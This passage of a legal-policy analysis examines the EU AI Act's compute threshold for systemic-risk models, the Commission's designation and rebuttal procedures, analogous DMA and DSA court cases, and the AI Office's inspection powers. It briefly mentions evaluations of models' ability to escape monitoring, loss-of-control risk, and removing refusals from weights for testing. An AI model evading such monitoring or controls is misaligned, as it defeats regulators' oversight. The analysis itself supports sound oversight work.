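Whether the threshold is now too high or too low depends on its purpose. If the aim is to find every model as capable as one that used 10^25 FLOP in the first year, the threshold should have fallen to 2.5×10^24. If the aim is to find models close to the current best, it should have risen to 1.6×10^26, which is half the largest run, as the original threshold was. Erben and colleagues leave open whether the regulator should learn from the first models to reach new abilities or cover every model with a given ability, including later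 ones trained with less compute.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports a test that moves with the most capable current models, but the reason for caring about systemic risk seems to support covering every model with a given ability. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon in 2025, a model with the same ability is not harmless in 2027 merely because better ones exist. As Erben and colleagues point out, society may have become better prepared by then, in which case the old level of ability would matter less. But that depends on the particular risk and the defences against it, and the relative definition applies whether or not society is better prepared.

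Erben and colleagues suggest, among other options, tying the threshold to the frontier, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run. This would remove the mismatch with the Act's definition, but one company's enormous run could free every other company from the presumption. A single run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold to 10^27, even if the other companies' models were no less capable than before. Another problem is that the figures for "known" runs are mostly outside estimates, because companies usually keep their compute secret.

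### Changing the tests by delegated act

The Commission can change both tests by delegated act, without a new law. EU legislators often grant this power over technical parts of a law so that they don't have to reopen the whole text. Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute threshold and add benchmarks and indicators for high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4) lets it specify and update the Annex XIII criteria.

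Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and notifies the Parliament and the Council. Either institution then has three months to object, and can extend this by another three. A new threshold adopted on 1 January would normally apply from April, or from July if one of the institutions extended the period. Preparing the act would add months before adoption. The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts.

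A delegated act can change the compute threshold but not the definition of high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64). The Commission can therefore reduce the mismatch between the two through regular updates, but can't remove it. Erben and colleagues suggested reviews twice a year, looking at how many models are above the threshold, how much new models have improved and how much more efficient methods have become.

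Article 51(3) provides for changing the thresholds to keep them in line with the state of the art, including developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but it doesn't specify whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, since developers can reach the same ability with less compute. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with ordinary models, which is a reason to raise it.

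The power to add benchmarks may prove the more useful one. At present, only compute or a heavy modification requires a provider to notify the Commission. If the Commission added a capability test by delegated act, meeting that test could also trigger notification.

The Commission de-prioritised work on more detailed Annex XIII criteria for designating systemic-risk models in 2026, according to an internal document from early that year. Bertuzzi reported this in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) for MLex, a regulatory news service. The Commission can still designate models under the existing list. But apart from the figure of 10,000 business users, providers of models below the compute threshold have little basis for judging in advance how close they are to designation.

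### The dispute over the threshold

The chairs of the expert groups that drafted the code of practice assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be in the upper tier. Erben and colleagues wanted the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They concluded in 2025 that 10^25 FLOP would capture too many, including older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and recommended raising the threshold to 10^26.

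France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to reduce the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and one of the code's chairs, also supported revising it and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief the member states at an AI Board meeting in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law.

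By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described it as a product of 2023 and reported that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the following months. The amending regulation of July 2026 left the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's enforcement powers began the next week.

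The best argument for raising the threshold is that the AI Office has few people to evaluate models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit in July 2026. That would be three people per model if there were 12 models, but fewer than one if there were 60, and the unit could then hardly examine any model thoroughly. However, providers do most of the assessment, and the Office can choose which models to examine closely. A long list is therefore a smaller problem if the Office isn't expected to treat all models alike.

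The burden on small companies is harder to judge. A European developer's model trained with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP may be far less capable than the leading models, yet the developer has the same duties to assess systemic risks and protect the model against cyberattack. It can present a rebuttal, and the Commission has said that it will consider how far a model is above the threshold. That should help the developer of a model at 1.1×10^25 FLOP more than one at 9×10^25. But the developer has to produce the evidence, and its duties continue while it waits for an answer.

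The same argument has started in the United States over a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 that leading models use. He warned that it would impose costs on smaller developers and could favour better-funded rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

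Four days after Sacks spoke, Anthropic disclosed figures that weaken the case for a higher threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which he attributes to rapid progress in algorithms. Some of these models set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

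The totals include reinforcement learning as well as pre-training, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. They are therefore roughly comparable with the EU's count, although Anthropic may treat private synthetic data differently. The statement covers most Claude models but not all, so Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more compute. backslashN also warned that if developers can reach the frontier with less compute, unmonitored clusters may soon be able to train dangerous models, which would be a problem for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters of chips.

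Kaplan's other evidence is less damaging to the EU's test. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training, but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. This suggests that a measure of pretraining alone would miss a lot of progress. The EU also counts compute from reinforcement learning, so its threshold should pick up some of that progress.

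If the Commission had followed the 2025 recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have been below it. The presumption wouldn't have applied to these models, which include some of the most capable in the world. The Commission would have had to find out about them and make the case for designating them itself.

Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported a California law that uses that threshold, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said that a 10^26 threshold could miss highly capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He argued that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Recommending it anyway is some evidence of good faith, but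 a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a small one, as Sacks complained, and outsiders can't check the efficiency claim while other companies keep their figures secret.

McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not only the size of a single training run. Under Anthropic's proposal for pacing AI development, evaluations would cover a finished model's capabilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and AI's role in building new systems. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part.

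On 16 November 2026, the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents commercial and non-commercial interests, on recent developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither the compute threshold nor Annex XIII yet includes an indicator for that automation, and the Commission would need a delegated act to add one.

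## The designation procedure and how providers can contest it

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the designation procedure in six short paragraphs. Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission and must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, but the Commission has no deadlines. The Act contains little about providers' rights, which come mainly from general EU law and from court cases about two older laws under which the Commission designates companies and online services.

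### One model from notice to reassessment

Take an invented model whose provider plans a single training run of 70 days, using 1.4×10^25 FLOP at a steady rate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The provider estimates the model's compute and sees that it will cross the threshold |
| 12 March 2027 | It notifies the Commission and files a rebuttal with the notice |
| 22 March 2027 | Training begins |
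| 11 May 2027 | Compute used so far passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 31 May 2027 | Training ends |
| 18 June 2027 | The Commission accepts the rebuttal |
| 21 January 2028 | The scientific panel sends a qualified alert about the model |
| 3 April 2028 | The Commission designates the model under Article 52(4) |
| 3 October 2028 | The provider can first request a reassessment |
| 15 December 2028 | The Commission reassesses the model and keeps the designation |
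| 15 June 2029 | The provider can request another reassessment |

The two weeks begin on the working day after the provider makes its estimate, under a rule on time limits in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The provider therefore has until the middle of March at the latest, but it is supposed to give notice "without delay".

Because the notice comes so early, the provider has to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. The European Commission therefore accepts forecasts, including scaling analyses, which predict a large model's test scores from those of smaller versions. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will use. In this example, the provider forecasts that the model will score well below the leading models, and the Commission finds this convincing.

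According to *Recital 112*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, early notice is especially important for open-source models because the necessary safety measures may be harder to put in place after an open release. But the Act has no waiting period. The provider could publish the model's parameters on 31 May without waiting for the Commission's answer, and if the Commission then rejected the rebuttal, anyone might already have a copy.

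A rebuttal doesn't suspend the systemic-risk duties. Article 51 ties the presumption to compute already used, so on a literal reading the model gets its status on 11 May, two months after the notice. The provider then has the duties for 38 days, until it learns that the Commission has accepted its arguments. If the Commission had taken a year to decide, the duties would have lasted about a year.

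Article 52 mentions only the rejection of a rebuttal. The Commission's guidelines set the terms of an acceptance and still allow the Commission to designate the model later under the Annex XIII criteria. In the example, the model still trails the leaders in January 2028, so the facts behind the acceptance haven't changed. But thousands of European companies now use it to handle customer accounts, and a majority of the scientific panel has seen evidence that a simple trick makes it reveal private data. The panel sends an alert, and in April the Commission designates the model because of its impact.

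A provider can request a reassessment six months after designation. Under Article 52(5), the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision", so the provider can't use it to reargue the original decision. The provider has about two months to challenge that decision in court, so the deadline will have passed by the time it can request a reassessment.

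Falling further behind the leading models should count as a new reason, since the test compares a model with the most advanced ones. A fix for the privacy flaw might not count, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal and probably wouldn't accept them in a reassessment either.

The Commission must take a provider's request for reassessment into account, but Article 52(5) does not require it to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. If it declines to reassess, the provider can apparently ask again as soon as it has new reasons.

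Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep its public list of systemic-risk models up to date. Read literally, this puts the invented model on the list in May 2027, removes it in June and returns it in April 2028. The Commission might reasonably leave a model off the list while it considers a rebuttal, but the Act does not provide for this.

### Models with no right to a reassessment

Article 52(5) gives providers the right to request a reassessment only if the European Commission designated their model under Article 52(4). Providers don't have this right if they notified the Commission of their model and filed no rebuttal, if their rebuttal failed, or if the Commission designated their model after they failed to notify.

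The difference may exist because a designation under Article 52(4) depends on the Commission's judgement of a model's capabilities and reach, which can go out of date, while the compute threshold depends on total training compute, which can only increase. But systemic-risk status is based on high-impact capabilities, which a model can lose simply because better models appear.

Suppose a company trained a model with 1.2×10^25 FLOP in 2025 and notified the Commission. By 2029 the model is far behind the leaders but still on sale. The company could have filed a rebuttal only with its original notice, when the model was close to the frontier and a rebuttal would have failed. A competitor whose model the Commission designated under Article 52(4) could request a reassessment every six months. The company that followed the ordinary route has fewer chances to contest its status, which looks like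 an oversight.

The company could still ask the Commission to reconsider. EU courts have long accepted that substantial new facts can justify reopening a final decision, but this applies only if the company received one. The Commission could also raise the compute threshold, which would remove the presumption for every model below the new figure.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

The scientific panel has 60 members, the most that the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows. If enough suitable people apply, the Commission must choose one to three people from each country in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must be EEA nationals. Members can't work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

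A majority of all the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 votes on a full panel. The panel's rules of procedure must also cover voting by silence, in which members who don't reply normally count as agreeing. If the panel can use this method for alerts, 31 votes will be much easier to get.

According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic-risk status in Article 51. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider.

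Article 52(4) allows designation after an alert that a model poses a concrete risk, but it doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions for systemic-risk status. This is strange, because the second kind of alert seems the more natural reason for designation. The drafters may have expected such alerts to concern models above the compute threshold whose providers hadn't notified the Commission, which can designate those models under Article 52(1). However, Article 51(1)(b) refers to qualified alerts without limiting the ground. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an explainer on artificialintelligenceact.eu, likewise describes designation as a possible result of an alert on either ground.

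The gap should matter little in practice, because the Commission can use the evidence in any alert to designate a model on its own initiative. A provider might object that the Commission had relied on the wrong kind of alert, but only if the Commission cited that alert as its legal basis.

The panel is limited more by its access to evidence, because it can't demand documents directly from a provider. The rapporteur, the member leading the work on a task, must get the support of a third of the panel (20 members) and then ask the AI Office to have the Commission request the documents. The rapporteur has to show that the task is impossible without them, and the AI Office can refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. An alert is therefore likely to be based mostly on public information and the members' own tests.

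Members may prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the European Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested. This may discourage busy academics from writing alerts, though probably less than having to persuade 30 colleagues does.

The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to act, and it can pause that period by asking for more information. It must inform the AI Board before it requests documents, evaluates the model or requires changes. If it does none of these, it closes the alert. The Office must give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert, even one in which a panel majority raised a serious concern.

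The same regulation doesn't list designation among the possible responses, but the Commission can still designate the model, because an implementing regulation can't remove a power that the Act grants.

### Rights against a Commission decision

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 gives providers detailed rights when the European Commission is considering a fine. A provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages. It gets every document the findings mention, apart from confidential passages, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see almost the whole file. These rights don't apply to designation. If the Commission designates a model and also fines the provider for not reporting it, the provider can use these rights to contest the fine but not the designation, even though both depend on the same facts.

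A provider facing designation has to rely on Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes a decision that harms them, to see their file, and to receive reasons. The European Commission has promised to apply Article 41 before rejecting a rebuttal, by sending the provider a draft of the decision. It has made no such promise about designation, but the Charter binds it anyway. A provider that sued over a missing hearing would usually have to show that the hearing might have changed the outcome.

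Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), a company can ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul a decision addressed to it. The company has two months to do so, plus ten days that the Court's rules add for distance. If the Commission had rejected the rebuttal in the example on 18 June 2027, the provider would have had until the end of August to apply.

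The General Court can annul a designation but can't replace it with its own assessment. In technical matters, the judges mostly check whether the Commission had its facts right, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors. A court challenge doesn't suspend the provider's duties unless a judge orders it, and such orders are hard to get.

If a provider has waited too long for an answer to its rebuttal, it can formally call on the Commission to act under Article 265. If the Commission still hasn't taken a position after two months, the provider can sue it for failing to act. This process is slow, but it is the closest thing the provider has to a deadline.

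All this assumes that there is a decision to challenge. A provider that notifies its model without a rebuttal gets the status by law, so it has no decision to take to court. The EU courts also refuse to hear challenges to official findings that have no legal effect, and they rejected Apple's challenge over its messaging service iMessage on this ground. The Commission had put iMessage in a legal category to which no duties yet applied, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the General Court in Joined Cases T-1079/23, T-1080/23* (2026).

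If an EU body announced that a company had automated 80% of its research but attached no duties to the finding, the company probably couldn't have it annulled, however wrong it was. The company could go to court if the finding triggered duties. A public body might prefer to attach no duties because that seems less intrusive, but the company would then have less protection.

### Rebutting a presumption under the Digital Markets Act

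Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the market power of large online platforms, the Commission designates a company as a "gatekeeper" if it controls an important gateway between businesses and their customers, such as an app store. The Commission presumes this when the company passes certain thresholds, mainly 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and either a turnover of €7.5 billion there or a market value of €75 billion.

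The Digital Markets Act (DMA) and Article 52(2) of the AI Act use nearly the same wording to let a company above the thresholds rebut the presumption. Under both laws, the company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with its notification that the presumption "exceptionally" does not hold in its case. The courts haven't held that the DMA cases apply to AI models, but the shared wording makes those cases the best available guide to how judges would approach a rebuttal under Article 52.

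Challenges to designation have usually taken years. The table also includes two cases under the Digital Services Act, which has its own designation system.

| Company and service | Commission's decision | General Court's judgment | Months between | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 | Designation upheld |
| Meta (Messenger, Marketplace) | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 | Messenger upheld, Marketplace annulled |
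| Apple (App Store, iOS) | September 2023 | July 2026 | 34 | Designation upheld |
| Microsoft (Edge), challenged by Opera | February 2024 | September 2026 | 31 | Refusal to designate upheld |
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 | Designation upheld |
| Amazon Store | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 | Designation upheld |

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, obtained an expedited procedure. An AI provider would have good reason to request one too, since its model could be obsolete before an ordinary case ended. But *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (General Court of the European Union, 2024) records that ByteDance dropped some of its arguments to qualify. The Court also refused to suspend the designation during the case.

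ByteDance notified the Commission about TikTok on 3 July 2023, arguing that it shouldn't count as a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, ByteDance replied a week later, and the Commission designated ByteDance a gatekeeper on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU by then, so ByteDance was presumed to be a gatekeeper, and the dispute was about what it would take to rebut that presumption.

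ByteDance argued that most of its market value came from China, that its EU turnover was low, that many TikTok users also used rival services, and that it was a challenger whose features Meta and Google had copied. The General Court rejected each argument (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23*, 2024). It found that TikTok may have been a challenger in 2018 but had since grown to half the size of Facebook and of Instagram. It also found that the Commission had made some errors, but that none affected the result. A designation under the AI Act could survive errors in the same way, because it is based on an overall assessment of seven criteria and an error about one might not change the conclusion.

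Parts of the judgment help companies. The Commission accepted that a company may use non-numerical arguments, and the General Court of the European Union found it artificial to separate such arguments from figures that support them. An AI provider could therefore argue that its model is weaker than its benchmark scores suggest, for example because the test questions had leaked into the training data.

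ByteDance's appeal to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, concerns how much proof is needed to rebut the presumption. The General Court had required arguments that call the presumption into question with "a high degree of plausibility". ByteDance wanted a lower standard, under which raising doubts would be enough. According to *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, a Wolters Kluwer blog post on the hearing, ByteDance argued that the General Court had merged two separate tests and made rebuttal excessively difficult.

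On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, a legal adviser whose opinions don't bind the judges, advised the Court of Justice to dismiss the appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the high standard, under which arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi also concluded that the Commission can't reject arguments that meet this standard without opening an investigation, and that a company must submit all its evidence with the notification.

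The last point would be very hard on AI providers. ByteDance was arguing about a service that had run for years, but an AI provider that notifies the Commission before training has only forecasts. If the judges read "with its notification" equally strictly in the AI Act, the provider couldn't add test results when the model was finished. It could ask the Commission to consider them, but the Commission wouldn't have to agree. A fairer rule would allow new evidence at least until the Commission decides, and the Commission's promise to hear the provider before a rejection suggests it will be more flexible than the strict reading requires.

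The two laws also differ in a way that affects the burden of proof. Under the DMA, a company with strong arguments gets an investigation, in which the Commission gathers evidence before it decides. Article 52 has no investigation stage. The Commission nevertheless makes its final decision on a rebuttal using the DMA's test for opening an investigation, which is whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The word "manifestly" doesn't appear in Article 52. Under Article 52(3), the Commission rejects a rebuttal if the arguments are insufficiently substantiated and the provider hasn't been able to "demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk.

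A provider might use this difference to argue that the Commission has invented an obstacle that isn't in the AI Act. The Commission could reply that "demonstrate" is an even stricter standard, because casting serious doubt on a presumption is easier than proving the opposite. The Commission seems to have the better argument on the words alone. However, compute is an increasingly poor guide to capability, and judges might hesitate to demand near-certainty from a company whose model narrowly passed an ageing threshold.

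Commentators have also criticised the DMA's approach. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2024) described the ByteDance judgment as a reversal of the burden of proof that limits the rights of defence. Schrepel points out that in ordinary competition cases the authority bears the burden of proof, and companies can bring new evidence to the General Court. Defenders of a presumption usually argue that it saves time, since without one the Commission might need years to establish what the thresholds indicate at once. That argument is stronger when the threshold is closely related to what the law is meant to regulate. A platform's user numbers are more closely related to its role as a gateway than training compute is to what a model can do.

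### Accepted rebuttals and designation below the thresholds

The Commission has accepted rebuttals under the DMA. On 12 February 2024 it closed its investigations into iMessage and into Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service without designating any of them, although all had met the thresholds. The iMessage investigation took five months.

Opera, which makes a rival browser, challenged the decision on Edge and lost. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026) summarises the judges' reasons for agreeing with the Commission. Edge had few users compared with other browsers, even though Microsoft installed it on every Windows computer. Microsoft also had limited control over it, because Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that other companies use too.

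An AI provider could make a similar case under Article 52(2) by comparing its model's benchmark scores with those of the leading models. Edge's case was easier to judge because browsers can be compared by number of users. Benchmarks can rank the same models differently, and a provider will naturally choose one on which its model does badly. The Commission would need to check whether the provider had made a serious effort to get good results.

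The General Court also accepted that Opera had the right to sue. If judges took the same view under the AI Act, a rival provider might challenge the Commission for accepting a rebuttal. This could be a useful check, since the provider whose rebuttal was accepted has no reason to challenge the decision. But a rival would first have to learn of the decision, and Article 52 requires the Commission to publish only the list of systemic-risk models. A safety organisation would probably find it harder to establish a right to sue, because the EU courts usually require a decision to affect the claimant in a way that sets it apart from everyone else.

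The Commission has also designated a service that didn't meet all the thresholds. In April 2024, after an investigation, it added iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system, to Apple's designation. iPadOS had eleven times the required number of business users but slightly too few end-users. The Commission found that both groups were locked in to the system and expected the number of end-users to grow.

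Article 52(4) of the AI Act likewise lets the Commission designate models that fall below the threshold. When it designated iPadOS, the Commission could cite measured figures close to the thresholds, but it would usually have no such figures for an AI model far below 10^25 FLOP.

### Out-of-date facts and poor reasons

Meta won part of its case because the Commission ignored a recent change to Marketplace, Meta's service for buying and selling goods. On 31 July 2023 Meta limited how many items each user could list, which removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. Five weeks later the Commission designated Marketplace anyway, using data from the previous three years.

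The *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) annulled that part of the decision because the Commission must assess the facts as they stand when it decides, and it had neither analysed the change nor explained why it made no difference. By then the victory was mostly symbolic. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the Commission had already dropped the designation in 2025, when Marketplace fell below the user threshold.

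AI models change much more often than online marketplaces. If the Commission tested a model in March and designated it in September, the provider might have replaced it, given it new tools or removed a feature in between. The Commission wouldn't have to repeat every test, but it would have to address the changes and explain why they didn't matter. Otherwise a provider could win its challenge because the Commission's reasoning was inadequate, even if the model was dangerous. The Commission could then adopt a better-reasoned decision, but it would have lost time.

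The same problem would affect findings about AI research automation, perhaps more severely, because a company's research process can change within weeks when a better model becomes available. An assessor would do better to certify what happened during a stated past period, since later changes couldn't make that finding untrue.

Meta wanted the Commission to count only the Messenger users who didn't also use Facebook, but the judges decided that the Commission didn't have to exclude the overlap. In a separate case, Apple similarly tried to make a service look smaller by arguing that its app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were five services, of which only the one for phones met the thresholds. The judges found that all five had the same purpose and were one service.

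By analogy, a business that uses three of a provider's AI models could count as a user of each one. A provider would also struggle to avoid the compute threshold by giving versions of one model different names, because the Commission already treats them as a single model.

### Measurement methods and the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Like the AI Act, it refers to systemic risk and has the Commission make the designations.

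Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, disputed how the Commission had counted its users. The company sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell on its site, and only the second activity makes it a platform under the DSA. Zalando estimated that about 30 million people used the platform part, based on those sellers' share of its sales, while the Commission used the figure for the whole site, more than 83 million. In September 2025, the General Court sided with the Commission (*Zalando v Commission*, T-348/23). It held that the Commission could presume all 83 million had seen information from other sellers, because Zalando couldn't show which of them had.

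A company that can't separate the compute that counts from the compute that doesn't may have to count all of it. For example, an AI provider that kept poor records of its synthetic data might have to include compute that it could otherwise have excluded. A law on AI research automation could similarly presume that AI did any research task that the company can't show a person did. This would give companies a strong reason to keep records, but it would also inflate the figures of companies whose only fault was bad bookkeeping.

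Amazon objected to the threshold of 45 million users itself, arguing in *Amazon EU v Commission* (T-367/23, November 2025) that the rule violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business. The General Court disagreed, finding that the legislators had wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with so many users might pose systemic risks, for instance by spreading illegal products. Zalando and Amazon said they would appeal.

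The Amazon case suggests that a provider would have little chance of persuading judges that the 10^25 FLOP threshold is unlawful, even if most experts would now choose a different number. The provider can at least raise the issue, because the threshold is part of the legal basis for its designation. It can't use a challenge to its designation to attack the duties that follow. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, when Apple tried to attack one of the DMA's duties this way, the judges refused to consider the argument because that rule wasn't the basis for the designation.

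Companies have had more success challenging the legal form of a measurement method. The Commission charges very large platforms an annual fee for their supervision, based partly on how many users each has. It had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions. In September 2025, the General Court annulled those decisions in *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-55/24) and *TikTok Technology v Commission* (T-58/24). It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee and that the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, which the Parliament and the Council could have objected to. The court kept the fees in place for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the mistake.

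The Commission's rules for counting training compute are in its guidelines, which don't bind providers, rather than in a delegated act. Article 53(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt delegated acts on how to measure training compute for a provider's technical documentation, and those could supply a common method. A provider whose model exceeded 10^25 FLOP only because it had to count discarded synthetic data might argue that the Commission had no right to settle how to count such data in guidelines.

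The argument is weaker than the one Meta and TikTok won with. The DSA required a delegated act for the fee method, whereas Article 53(5) permits one but does not require it, and the Commission can say that its guidelines merely interpret the words "cumulative amount of computation". But the closer a model is to the threshold, the more its status depends on a counting rule that the Parliament and the Council never had the chance to reject.

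The counting rules would matter even more for AI research automation. FLOP has a fairly clear meaning even before the Commission interprets it, but "80% of research" means almost nothing until somebody decides whether to count tasks, working hours, lines of code or the effect on the speed of progress. Under Article 290 TFEU, EU legislators can't delegate the essential elements of a law, so they would have to choose the basic measure themselves and could leave only the details to the Commission.

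## What the Commission can inspect, and what it has done so far

The Commission learns about a model mainly from its provider. If it needs more, it can demand documents and other information under Article 91 of the AI Act, and it can test the model itself under Article 92. It has only had these powers since 2 August 2026, so its record is short, and almost all of its known actions have been asking questions.

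### What providers hand over

A provider's notification contains little beyond an estimate of training compute and any rebuttal. The European Commission gets much more information through the code of practice, which it says most of the relevant providers have signed. The code's safety and security chapter calls for a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk overall, and a Model Report, which covers a single model.

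A signatory has to complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and then has five working days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Model Report is due when the model goes on the market, but a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim version then and deliver the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office may therefore get the main evidence about a model only on the day of its release, or up to three weeks later.

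The framework must set out risk tiers, levels of danger that the company defines itself, mainly by what a model can do. Measure 1.1 of the code also requires the company to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions.

Suppose a company defines three tiers for AI research. AI speeds up the staff at the first, can do any task a junior researcher does at the second, and compresses two years of progress into one at the third. The company's best model has reached the first tier, and the company estimates in its framework a 30% chance of a second-tier model by the end of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of 2028. This gives the AI Office some of the early warning it gets from compute, though with much less precision. The company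 has a reason to be vague, but if it reaches the second tier in March 2027, the AI Office can ask what the company misjudged in its forecast.

The code doesn't require signatories to define a tier for AI research automation. They must all assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. An appendix lists the ability to automate AI research as one of many capabilities that can contribute to such risks. A company could assess it under loss of control without defining a separate tier, and so never forecast it.

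The Model Report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. A general paragraph would probably satisfy this, because the code doesn't require the company to report the share of tasks or hours the model accounts for.

Frameworks must also specify who in the company is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this part of the code, distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is sound. This allocation should give an investigator a specific person to question about a doubtful figure.

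The main weakness of these documents is that the companies decide what to measure. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal on a test task didn't show whether the model could have done it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule and 40% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's rule is the cautious one, and the company disclosed it, but a company that used the other rule would report the same model as much less capable.

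Martino Lena wants the AI Office to maintain a public list of the points at which companies make such judgements, and to have each company record there what it decided and why. The Office could then compare companies without imposing its own standard. In an open letter, which Uuk summarised in November, a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament argues that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The group wants the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including compute figures and test results.

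### Demanding information and testing models

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that the Act requires, plus any other information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before the Commission sends a request. Ignoring a request, or answering it with incorrect or misleading information, is itself a ground for a fine.

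Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate models with systemic-risk status to investigate EU-level systemic risks, particularly after a qualified alert. In both cases it must consult the AI Board first. A provider that denies access risks a fine.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which details the European Commission's inspection powers, entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission can ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which is how customers' software normally uses a model. It can also ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission's access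 can match that of the company's own employees.

Access to the weights would largely solve the problem of refusals, because evaluators could retrain the model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do. Through an API, they usually see the model with its safeguards on.

The European Commission can also set a minimum speed for its access to a model. Testing an AI agent may take thousands of runs, and a provider that allowed them too slowly could prevent a proper test without formally refusing access.

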